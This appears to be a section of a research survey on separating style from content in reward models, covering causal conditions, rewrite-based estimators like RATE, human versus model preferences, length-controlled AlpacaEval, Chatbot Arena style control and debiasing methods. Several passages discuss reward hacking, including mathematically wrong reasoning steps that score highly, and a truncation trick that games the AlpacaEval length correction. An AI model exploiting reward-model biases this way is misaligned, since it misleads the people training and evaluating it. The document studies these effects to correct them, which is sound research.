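Real data can approach perfect correlation between style and content, and the closer it gets, the more labels a researcher needs to separate their effects. If style agreed with content in 99% of pairs instead of 80%, estimating the style weight equally precisely would take about 16 times as many labels, and if they agreed in every pair, no number of labels would be enough.

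In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately correlated size with colour in the training data. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task that cube always had the same colour. On the picking-up task, a standard reward model was 98% accurate on pairs like those in training but only 54% accurate once the researchers swapped the colours. A model trained on images fell to 16.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was evidently relying on colour.

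The standard model did much better on the pushing task, with 98.7% accuracy after the swap. Size and colour explained the training labels equally well in both tasks, so something else, such as how easily the network could extract each feature, must have determined how much the model relied on each. Hwang and colleagues also increased the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task, but standard models improved only marginally. Their own method also used the rater's stated reason, that the cube was larger. With 2,000 comparisons, it reached 91.3% accuracy on the picking-up task after the swap.

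### Conditions for a causal interpretation

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out the conditions under which a reward model's predictions are causal, meaning that they describe what raters would choose if someone showed them a given prompt and pair of answers. Three are standard in causal inference:

- **Consistency:** the recorded label is the one the rater would have given if an experimenter had assigned that prompt and pair.
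- **No unobserved confounding:** among cases with the same recorded variables, the prompt and answers a rater sees are unrelated to how that rater would judge them. The medical experts in the earlier example violate this condition if nobody records their expertise.
- **Positivity:** every prompt and pair of interest has some chance of appearing in the data. This is the formal version of overlap.

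Under these conditions, the observed preference rate for a prompt and pair of answers equals the rate under intervention. But positivity fails for whole texts, because almost every new answer is one that no rater has seen.

The weaker version assumes that the reward depends on the text only through a limited number of latent features, such as correctness, relevance and polish. The data then need to contain every combination of those features, but not every text. The model can use what it learns from a plain, correct answer about volcanoes to score a plain, correct answer about tides.

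This makes positivity achievable but requires the model to recover the right features from the text. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) defines latent variables as identifiable if the observed data determine them uniquely, up to certain indeterminacies. According to the paper, if they are not identifiable, several sets of features could fit the same observations, and the model may learn a set that mixes content with style.

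If raters like polish, a reward model that meets all of these conditions will correctly estimate the effect of polish and reward it, because none of the conditions requires raters to be indifferent to style.

### When the informative pairs are rare

Positivity can hold even when some combinations are rare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers separately on several qualities. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following. They raised the correlation between the two qualities in the training data from 0 to 0.9, keeping the number of training pairs at 15,000. One test set resembled the training data, and another had a correlation of −0.8, so truthful answers in it tended to follow instructions badly.

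| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy with correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on similar pairs and by 6.7 points on reversed ones, so a developer who tested only on similar pairs would have missed most of the drop.

Only part of the gap between the two test sets comes from training. Even the model trained on uncorrelated qualities did 4.8 points worse on the reversed pairs, probably because they are harder. When one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better, the two advantages partly cancel, so the true rewards are closer. The fall from 64.5% to 57.8% is better evidence of harm because the test pairs stayed the same. Both qualities count towards the true reward, so the experiment concerns how a model divides credit between two real causes. It does not include a style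 feature that the model should ignore.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this a statistical problem rather than a failure of identifiability. By a rough calculation, if the differences in the two scores were normally distributed, one answer would score higher on the first quality and the other on the second in half of all pairs at a correlation of 0, but in only about 14% at 0.9. That leaves about 2,150 of the 15,000 pairs, instead of 7,500, to show which quality matters more. Some information remains, unlike in the proof by Liu and colleagues.

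Poor overlap can also lead a model to rely on content when it should learn style. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise the style of different Bible translations. They varied how much content the styles shared, from separate passages for each style to the same passages in every style. Classifiers trained with little shared content did worse when content no longer indicated the style, while those trained with more shared content held up better. The problem therefore lies in the lack of overlap rather than in anything peculiar to style.

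### Whether more labels help

Wang and colleagues are more pessimistic about collecting data. They divide a reward model's error into a reducible part, caused by limited data or a limited model, and an irreducible part, caused by noise and imperfections in the data. They place spurious correlations in the irreducible part and argue that neither more data nor a more complex model can remove them. They add that more data may even make reward hacking worse.

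The pessimistic view that the error is "irreducible" is right when raters themselves respond to style, as in the paper's example of annotators who unintentionally favour flattering answers. It is also right if content and style always agree in the data, whatever the raters care about. But "irreducible" is a slightly odd word here, since it usually refers to noise that no model can predict. A taste for flattery is predictable, and a reward model will learn it more accurately as the labels accumulate. It is an error only compared with the judgments the designer wanted.

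Their other example is less clear-cut. They say a reward model may learn to prefer long answers if these are over-represented and favoured among the high-reward examples. If raters like length for its own sake, more labels will not remove this preference. If long answers tend to be better, more labels will help if the data include some poor long answers and good short ones, and the model can distinguish the good answers from the poor ones. In that case, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar are right to treat the problem as statistical.

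Which labels a developer adds matters as much as how many. In the rough calculation for UltraFeedback, a developer would need about 52,000 pairs to get 7,500 informative ones at a correlation of 0.9, but only 15,000 if they could choose pairs so that half were informative.

If the model detects content poorly, more labels may not help, but a better model could, contrary to what Wang and colleagues say about model complexity. A larger model will not necessarily detect content better, though. In the itch-scratching task, Tien and colleagues tried more data, larger reward models, noise-free preferences and removing irrelevant inputs, and the robot still failed to scratch the itch. Performance rose sharply only when they gave the reward model an extra input that recorded whether a successful scratch had occurred.

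## Measuring how much style moves a rating

Ordinary preference labels don't show whether raters prefer polished answers for their polish or because those answers tend to be better. A more direct test is to write the same answer in two styles and compare the scores a rater or reward model gives each version. Language models can easily produce such pairs, but a model told to change only an answer's length usually changes other things too.

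### Why average scores mislead

The simplest way to estimate the effect of length is to subtract the average score of short answers from that of long ones. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) show in *RATE* that this estimate can be wrong when length is correlated with something else that affects the score. They used a sentiment classifier as a reward model, so positive film reviews scored highly and length should have made almost no difference. They then resampled the reviews to make length and sentiment increasingly correlated. In the most extreme dataset, all 4,574 positive reviews were long and all 4,574 negative ones were short, so subtracting the averages measured the effect of sentiment rather than length.

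The quantity they want is the change in an answer's score when only its length changes. Let W be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and let y(1) and y(0) be two versions of an answer to prompt x that differ only in W. If R is the reward, there are three averages to choose from:

- The average treatment effect (ATE) covers all answers: E( R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0)) ).
- The average effect on the treated (ATT) is the same average over the answers that were long to begin with.
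- The average effect on the untreated (ATU) is the average over the answers that were short to begin with.

Removing headings from answers that have them can change ratings by a different amount than adding headings to answers that lack them. If writers add headings mainly where an answer needs them, removing those headings would lower ratings more than adding headings to the other answers would raise them. The data contain only one version of each answer, so researchers have to write the other.

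### Rewriting an answer twice

RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. It has three steps:

1. A language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) rewrites the answer to give the attribute its opposite value, for example making a short answer longer, with an instruction to change nothing else.
2. The same model rewrites the result back to the original value.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the researchers subtract the score of the W = 0 version from that of the W = 1 version. They do not use the original answer's score.

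The second rewrite is needed because the first one also tidies the text. In one test, the attribute was whether a film review began with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. Reber and colleagues added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One such review, which misspelt many actors' names, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero.

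Write Re(y, w) for the answer y rewritten to have attribute value w. The estimated effect for a single answer is

R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) if W was 1, and

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if W was 0.

Averaging the first expression over the answers with W = 1 estimates the ATT, and averaging the second over the rest estimates the ATU. The ATE is the average of the two, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

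Comparing two rewrites works under two assumptions about the rewriter's unintended changes. They must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o should be as likely to fix typos when lengthening an answer as when shortening one. They must also have an additive effect on the reward, so that a typo lowers it by the same amount in a long answer as in a short one. The reward is then a + b, where a depends on the attribute and on everything the rewriter leaves alone, and b depends on what it may change by accident. An original and its rewrite can differ in b, but two rewrites have the same b on average, so the average difference between their scores comes only from a. Reber and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient for unbiased estimates, but don't present them as likely to hold exactly.

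As the number of misspelt words in reviews that began with a vowel increased, the estimates from simple averages and from single rewrites became more negative, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. Single rewrites did much better in the test with the sentiment classifier, but their estimates still drifted as length and sentiment became more correlated.

### One rewrite compared with two

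The appendix of *RATE* lists scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model, for small random samples of answers and their rewrites. Averaging these scores gives the effects below, in thousandths of a point. Most of the sampled texts score between 40 and 190 on this scale.

| Attribute | Answers | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 8 | +18.8 | +2.0 |
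| Greater helpfulness | 8 | +33.4 | +4.2 |
| Greater complexity | 10 | −0.8 | +6.2 |
| Positive sentiment, film reviews | 8 | +3.8 | +7.5 |
| Positive sentiment, chatbot answers | 10 | +15.8 | +20.1 |

Samples this small cannot establish the size of any effect, but Reber and colleagues also found clear differences between the two methods on their full datasets. Simple averages were further off. Across several leading reward models, they gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. One of these models was built to reduce biases in an earlier model, including its preference for length. Its improvement on length looked smaller under RATE than under simple averages, and it may have started to penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the length bias attributed to reward models could be an artifact of comparing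 averages.

However, a fall in the estimate is not always a correction. In one example from the sampled texts, a short answer about solid-state drives scored 0.134, its longer version 0.174 and the re-shortened version 0.163. The original only listed "smaller form factors" as an advantage. The longer version explained that the drives are smaller than hard disks and suit compact devices, and the re-shortened version kept that explanation. Comparing the two rewrites therefore removes some of the effect of the added information, and they may also differ less in length than the original and the longer version do.

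The double rewrite does worse on the helpfulness example. GPT-4o reduced a useful summary of treatments for anxiety to "There are pills and talking," and the score fell from 164 to 47. When asked to make this helpful again, it could not recover the lost facts, so it asked the user for more details, and that reply scored 40. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives helpfulness a slightly negative effect, while comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a large positive one. Rewriting twice cancels out spelling corrections well, but the second rewrite cannot restore content that the first removed.

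### People and reward models on the same pairs

RATE measures what a reward model responds to. To find out whether the model has learned the raters' taste, researchers have to show people the same pairs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrite it again to remove the feature. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The judges were paid online workers, except for vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves. Four public reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data, scored the same pairs.

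People chose the longer answer in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. People chose the answer with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the models did so in 47.5%. About 90 pairs per feature had a clear human majority, so each human figure has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, much smaller than either gap between people and models.

The raters probably disliked length less than the 33.7% figure suggests, because taking the majority vote exaggerates a weak preference. If each rater had independently chosen the longer answer 39% of the time, it would have won about 34% of the majority votes. The raters also disagreed often: the published agreement rate implies that only about one in six votes on length was unanimous, compared with one in four if all three raters had chosen at random.

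This result conflicts with the observational data in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, where longer answers received higher ratings, perhaps because they also had better content.

One study shows the same contrast for jargon. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one answer used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, people preferred the answer with jargon only 20.9% of the time. The two sets had different judges and questions, so the comparison is loose. But we would expect this gap if experts' answers contain both more jargon and better content, and a reward model then scores jargon higher because it appears alongside better content.

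The reward models scored the version with list structure higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. The preference for list structure comes from the raters, while much of the preference for length and jargon comes from how the models learned.

### Fine-tuning against the exaggerated features

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They selected training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as padding or jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. Each new pair kept the original winner, so the feature appeared only in the losing answer. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also added some ordinary chatbot comparisons. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

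| Feature | Change in how often models chose the exaggerated version | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

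The reward models' preference for each feature weakened, but their agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed almost the same. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the preference for longer answers to 45.2%, still above the human rate of 33.7%.

The method overcorrects where a reward model's preference already matches the raters', as with structure. This happens because the answer with the added feature in each pair is also the one that lost before the rewrite, so the feature predicts losing. These labels encourage the model to penalise the feature. To learn to ignore it, the model would need pairs in which the feature makes no difference.

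### Confident wording and missed errors

Style can also change what raters believe about the content. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five language models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. They collected 1,500 answers to requests for summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality, and another marked errors after being told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error were:

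| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |

Crowdworkers reported about a tenth as many errors as the researchers did in authoritative answers, but more than half as many in cautious ones. Complex language made little difference to the crowdworkers' figures. The researchers' rates are rough because they come from 300 answers split across five conditions, or about 60 in each, so the difference between 24.6% and 12.5% could be due to chance.

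In the causal graph, style can also affect the label through the rater's belief about correctness, so a rater who tries to reward only correct answers may still favour confident ones. The raters in Hosking and colleagues' study also had trouble judging criteria separately. When shown an answer to a different request, they marked it as less factual as well as less relevant, although their instructions were to judge facts independently of the request.

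Hosking and colleagues generated new answers under each instruction instead of rewriting existing ones, so the instructions changed content too. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Comparing crowdworkers with researchers is useful because it gives an independent assessment of the content. The study's correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality is harder to interpret, because confident wording may raise quality scores, but people may also perceive good answers as more assertive.

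### Whether LLM judges share human tastes

A language model used as a judge may favor different styles than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The judges also differed markedly from people on length and vagueness. The reward models chose flattery slightly less often than people did.

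Results from observational studies are less consistent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), people and two LLM judges rated 300 short responses from GPT-2. Length correlated at 0.16 with the human scores but at 0.09 and −0.11 with the judges' scores, so people favoured length slightly more than the judges did. Half of these responses had no more than 77 characters, so an extra sentence may have added something the reader needed. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) suggests the opposite for interview transcripts. In 10 of 40 cases of strong disagreement, LLM judges marked down a brief reply, such as "mm-hmm", that people rated more highly. The researchers picked these cases because the disagreement was large, so the count is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

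The differences also depend on the stylistic feature. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) analysed Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For all seven LLM judges, text length and bold type were associated with a gap between human and LLM judgments, but with opposite signs, so a single figure for a judge's "style bias" would hide the difference between the two features.

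Correlations like these can disappear under intervention. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared the scores of two versions of a Gemma judge and found that length and stylistic features were the strongest observable correlates of the gap between them. A language model then made two separate edits to each of the 24 texts with the most unusual gaps. One shortened the text while keeping every technical claim and number, and the other removed hedging and rhetorical emphasis without changing the length. Shortening changed the size of the gap by 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to 0.21), and removing hedging and emphasis changed it by 0.04 (−0.06 to 0.15). The gap apparently came from something that neither edit changed. The study edited only 24 texts, chosen for being extreme, so it cannot rule out modest effects in other texts.

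Small changes of wording can still affect reward model scores. *Not X, but When* (2026) examines a Mandarin construction that language models overuse, in which a sentence denies one thing before asserting another. Three reward models scored the original above a reordered version in 73–78% of untied pairs (57 to 67 pairs per model). Only the reordered versions had gone through an editor, however, so the preference may partly reflect slightly unnatural editing. A second edit restoring the original order, as in RATE, would help check this.

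### Length as a carrier of information

The earlier tests by Hu and colleagues, in which GPT-4 preferred detailed answers but marked down repeated text, belong to a more general account of length. They divide the quality that a judge perceives into two parts and assume that it grows with their sum:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abusive language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

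Hu and colleagues varied desirability by asking GPT-4 for biased, inconsistent, illogical, verbose or abusive answers, while keeping the information mass close to that of ordinary answers. Each type won far less than half of its comparisons with ordinary answers. The verbose answers were long but full of broad, unrelated details, so length without useful information did not help.

They also tested a prompt that asked for relevant, logical and detailed answers. On AlpacaEval it raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70.2%. The average gain across six sets of instructions was 16.5 points for GPT-4 and 23.4 points for GPT-3.5. A judge's verdict can therefore change a great deal when the same model is asked for more, but the prompt aimed to raise both parts at once, so the results cannot separate their effects.

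The decomposition does not measure how much of the association between length and preference is due to content. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of useful information, since a string of random words has high entropy but is useless to the reader. An irrelevant fact could add as much entropy as one that answers the question.

Hu and colleagues propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This stops a model from winning through length alone, but if length reflects information, the matching also holds part of the content fixed.

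### Changing one thing at a time

All these experiments depend on whether a writer can change one attribute without changing anything else. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer is a single sentence on the benefits of exercise. The longer version is also more specific and more technical, since it mentions jogging and cycling, recommends 30 minutes a day and refers to cortisol levels. People who rejected it may have disliked its length, its jargon or its clumsy phrasing.

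Their instructions for vagueness explicitly change the content. In the first rewrite, the model is told to give a broad overview without much detail, and in the second, to go deeper on the most relevant point. These changes go in opposite directions, so they do not cancel as corrected typos would. The method therefore measures the effect of replacing depth with breadth, which many designers would count as a change in content.

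Some answers do not have the attribute at all. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, the result asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". They read the rewrites to check for such cases, since there is no ground truth for the quality of a counterfactual. Their estimates were stable across datasets, which is evidence that accidental changes cancelled out. But an estimate can be stable even if another change always accompanies the attribute, such as extra facts in every lengthened answer.

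Length illustrates the difficulty, because extra words may repeat the answer, pad it or add information, and the experiments suggest that each has a different effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* similarly treats length as a mediator of several mechanisms, which preference data alone cannot fully separate. An instruction to make an answer "longer" lets the rewriter choose between repetition, padding and new information, so researchers who want to measure the effect of padding, or of added detail, have to ask for it explicitly and check that the rewrite contains it.

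## Adjusting for style that can be measured

Rewriting answers takes a capable editor and a lot of checking. If researchers can measure a stylistic feature, such as the number of words or headings, they can instead use existing labels to estimate which answer raters would have chosen if the two had matched on that feature. This is difficult because content also affects the labels and is harder to measure.

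### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

For each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, the GPT-4 Turbo judge gives the probability that the evaluated model (m) wrote a better answer than the baseline model (b). Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to these judgments:

P(m preferred) = σ(θₘ − θ_b + φ·tanh(d) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)·γₓ).

Each θ is a model's general strength, γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψ is how strongly a model's results depend on difficulty. d is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, in standard deviations. Tanh levels off, reaching 0.76 at one standard deviation and 0.96 at two, so further padding adds little.

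To get the length-controlled win rate, they delete the length term and average the predictions over all instructions:

LC win rate = 100 × meanₓ σ(θₘ − θ_b + (ψₘ − ψ_b)·γₓ).

Suppose a model is slightly weaker than the baseline (θₘ − θ_b = −0.2), its answers are one standard deviation longer, φ is 0.8, and difficulty makes no difference. Its log-odds are −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.41, which gives a win rate of 60%. Without the length term, the win rate is 45%.

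The result equals the controlled direct effect described earlier if φ measures only the judge's reaction to length. Dubois and colleagues estimate φ separately for each model by comparing instructions on which it wrote relatively long answers with those on which it wrote relatively short ones. If a model writes more when it knows more, φ will include some of the value of that knowledge.

A developer could exploit this by cutting every answer to a few characters, except the strong ones that are about as long as the baseline's. All the short answers are then bad, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers and got a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled rate of 25.9%. They reduced the latter to 12.2% by penalising large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results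 to the model first. The trick works because it destroys overlap, leaving no good short answers or bad long ones in the data. A simpler correction, which averages the win rates for longer-than-baseline and shorter-than-baseline answers, was far more vulnerable, and the same trick gained 40.8 points under it.

The researchers also asked models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table gives win rates in per cent.

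| Model | Raw: concise / standard / detailed | Length-controlled: concise / standard / detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |

Length control removes most of the variation for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly all of it for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still gains 12 points between the concise and detailed prompts. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found something similar with a model trained to obey length limits, whose length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the limit. The paper treats this as a sign that developers can still manipulate the measure. Some of the remaining variation may be legitimate, though, because a request for more detail changes an answer's content, and a judge should be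 able to reward that.

Controlling for length moved models with short answers up the ranking. A 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, and its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Its answers averaged just over half the length of the baseline's, so the higher win rate is partly an extrapolation to longer answers than it usually wrote. An open-source model from Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight places.

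Correcting AlpacaEval for length raised the correlation between its ranking and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07). This is probably because the GPT-4 Turbo judge favoured long answers more than the voters did. The closer match does not show that voters were indifferent to length, since Chatbot Arena did not yet correct for it.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

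Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, normally scores models with a Bradley–Terry regression on its users' votes. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to that regression:

P(left answer wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ·Z).

Each β is a model's score. Z lists the differences between the two answers in four features: token length, and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. Each feature has its own coefficient in γ. The length feature is the difference in tokens divided by the two answers' combined length, so it is only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The new β scores rank the models as if their answers had the same style.

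Length had by far the largest coefficient. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and Llama 3.1 405B came third.

The β scores account for each model's average quality, so γ depends mainly on how votes between the same two models change as the gap in style changes. The tendency of strong models to write long answers therefore can't make the length coefficient positive. But a model's longer answers may be its better ones. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where setting out the steps may make an answer both longer and better.

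Suppose voters' taste for length accounts for a coefficient of only 0.5, but the fitted coefficient is 1.0 because longer answers also explain more. If a model's answers are usually 0.3 longer on this scale, the correction subtracts 0.30 from its log-odds of winning instead of 0.15. That would cut a 50% win rate to 43% instead of 46%.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to the list of features. LMArena acknowledges the same problem here, since positive answers may also tend to be better.

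In 2026, Arena corrects for different things on different leaderboards. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard has used the standard Bradley–Terry model by default since August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. A coefficient estimated on one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another. Arena still publishes a style-controlled table for text. After a user reported in andreferretti's *Text style control is out of sync* that a 2026 model was missing, a maintainer added it by hand.

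In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to the regression for its text, vision, search and document rankings. They apply to votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. One term corrects for voters' preference for the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a model had when a model from the same company had written the earlier turns. The first correction is easy to justify because an answer's position on the screen is not part of its content. The second is harder to justify, since a model from the same company might continue the conversation better.

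Anyone can check these calculations because Arena has published its ranking code, as described in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Since July 2026, Arena has also ranked models with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. Those reward models will also learn the voters' preference for long answers unless their developers correct for it.

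### Removing length from a reward model's score

A leaderboard needs one score per model, but a reward model has to score every answer. Dubois and colleagues mention methods that train a reward model to predict length alongside the reward, in order to separate the two. ODIN, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), does this with two output heads, small final layers that read the same internal representation of an answer. One head produces a quality score q and the other a length score l. During training, the sum of the two has to predict the preference labels:

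P(answer 1 preferred) = σ((q₁ + l₁) − (q₂ + l₂)).

Further terms in the loss push l towards a high correlation with length and q towards zero correlation with it. After training, the developers discard the length head and use q as the reward.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead correct the scores of a finished reward model. They treat a score as true quality plus a bias that depends on length. To estimate the bias, they fit a smooth curve b to the scores of many answers of different lengths, and then subtract it:

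corrected score = r − b(length).

Adjusting scores for length requires no new labels or retraining, only a set of answers with their scores and lengths. The adjustment is correct if true quality is unrelated to length.

If quality and length go together, both methods can overcorrect. In the earlier invented example, with polish in place of length, the reward model has learned a lead of 1.0·C + 0.5·S, and content and style agree in 80% of pairs, which is a correlation of 0.6. When answer 1 is the more polished one, its average lead is therefore 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 points. Calibration subtracts 1.1·S, which leaves

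1.0·C − 0.6·S.

The corrected score is uncorrelated with polish, so ODIN's quality head could learn the same score if the penalty forced its correlation with polish to exactly zero. But a score that ignored polish would be 1.0·C. The corrected score counts polish against an answer, so training a policy on it would favour plain writing.

The result would be the same if the reward model's score had never depended on polish. More polished answers would still score 0.6 points higher on average, entirely because their content was better, and calibration would subtract 0.6·S from an unbiased score. Neither method measures content separately, so neither can distinguish the two cases.

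The regression for AlpacaEval is less prone to this error because its model term accounts for differences in average quality between models. Dubois and colleagues suggest using their correction in reward modelling too, but a developer would need some equivalent of the model term for individual answers.

### Averaging over features inside a reward model

These methods all require someone to name the stylistic feature in advance. In Causal Reward Adjustment, Song and colleagues search for such features inside a process reward model, the kind that scores each step of a mathematical solution. The method has three stages:

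1. They train sparse autoencoders on the reward model's internal activations, using more than 190,000 reasoning steps. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once.
2. They label a step as reward hacking if it is mathematically wrong but scores highly, and as normal otherwise. They then select features whose average activation differs clearly between the two groups (a t-statistic above 4 in size).
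3. For each new step, they set a selected feature to a range of values z, run the rest of the reward model each time, and average the scores.

The third stage follows the backdoor adjustment formula:

adjusted score(step) = Σ_z score(step with the feature set to z) · P(z),

where P(z) is the share of all steps in which the feature has roughly that value. The adjusted score then guides a search that keeps the four most promising partial solutions at each stage.

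Song and colleagues tested this with two reward models and three language models on two sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, the harder set, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations, by between 0.3 and 3.6 points. The scores of reward-hacking steps fell by about 0.04 on average, while the scores of normal steps barely changed. Editing randomly chosen features had almost no effect on either set of scores, so the accuracy gains probably don't come from the editing process itself.

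Averaging over the feature's values gives every step the same mixture of them, so a step's score no longer depends on how active the feature actually was. Fixing the feature at any single value would do the same. The choice of weights changes how the steps rank only if the feature's effect depends on the rest of the step.

The selected features may also not represent style. The labels in the second stage depend on both correctness and score, so the test selects any feature that distinguishes wrong, high-scoring steps from the rest. Such a feature could represent a stock phrase, a trace of the mistake itself, or a type of problem that the reward model scores inaccurately. Suppressing any of these might improve accuracy, so the results are good evidence that the features contribute to the reward model's errors, but weak evidence that they are the common cause in Song and colleagues' graph.

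### Adjusting without a reward model

Direct preference optimization has no separate score to correct, so Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, try to build the adjustment into training. They adjust for the context in which people wrote and judged the answers, which they call U, rather than for style itself. In one dataset, U records whether labellers were assessing helpfulness or harmlessness. In the other, from Reddit, it records which of 18 communities the discussion took place in.

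Their target is the preference rate averaged over contexts:

P(L | do(x, y₁, y₂)) = Σᵤ P(L | x, y₁, y₂, u) P(u).

To estimate it, they insert a description of the context u into the prompt x and train the policy π to minimise

−log σ(β·[log π(y_w | x, u)/π₀(y_w | x, u) − log π(y_l | x, u)/π₀(y_l | x, u)]),

averaged over the training pairs and several contexts. Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, π₀ is the starting model, and β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to it. The result is a trained policy rather than a corrected score.

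The table shows how often the trained policy ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one on new pairs.

| Language model | Reddit: ordinary / causal method | Helpful–harmless: ordinary / causal method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.6% / 64.5% | 57.4% / 58.2% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 60.6% / 63.7% | 58.2% / 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% / 64.5% | 60.2% / 62.9% |

All the published accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each test used 256 pairs. If so, the gains amount to 8 to 15 pairs on the Reddit data and 2 to 7 on the helpful–harmless data. Le and colleagues also had a larger language model compare the policies' answers with the preferred answers in the datasets. The causal method did better than ordinary training in five of six cases, by 0.3 to 2.2 points, but did worse with Qwen2.5-3B on the helpful–harmless data (57.5% against 58.2%).

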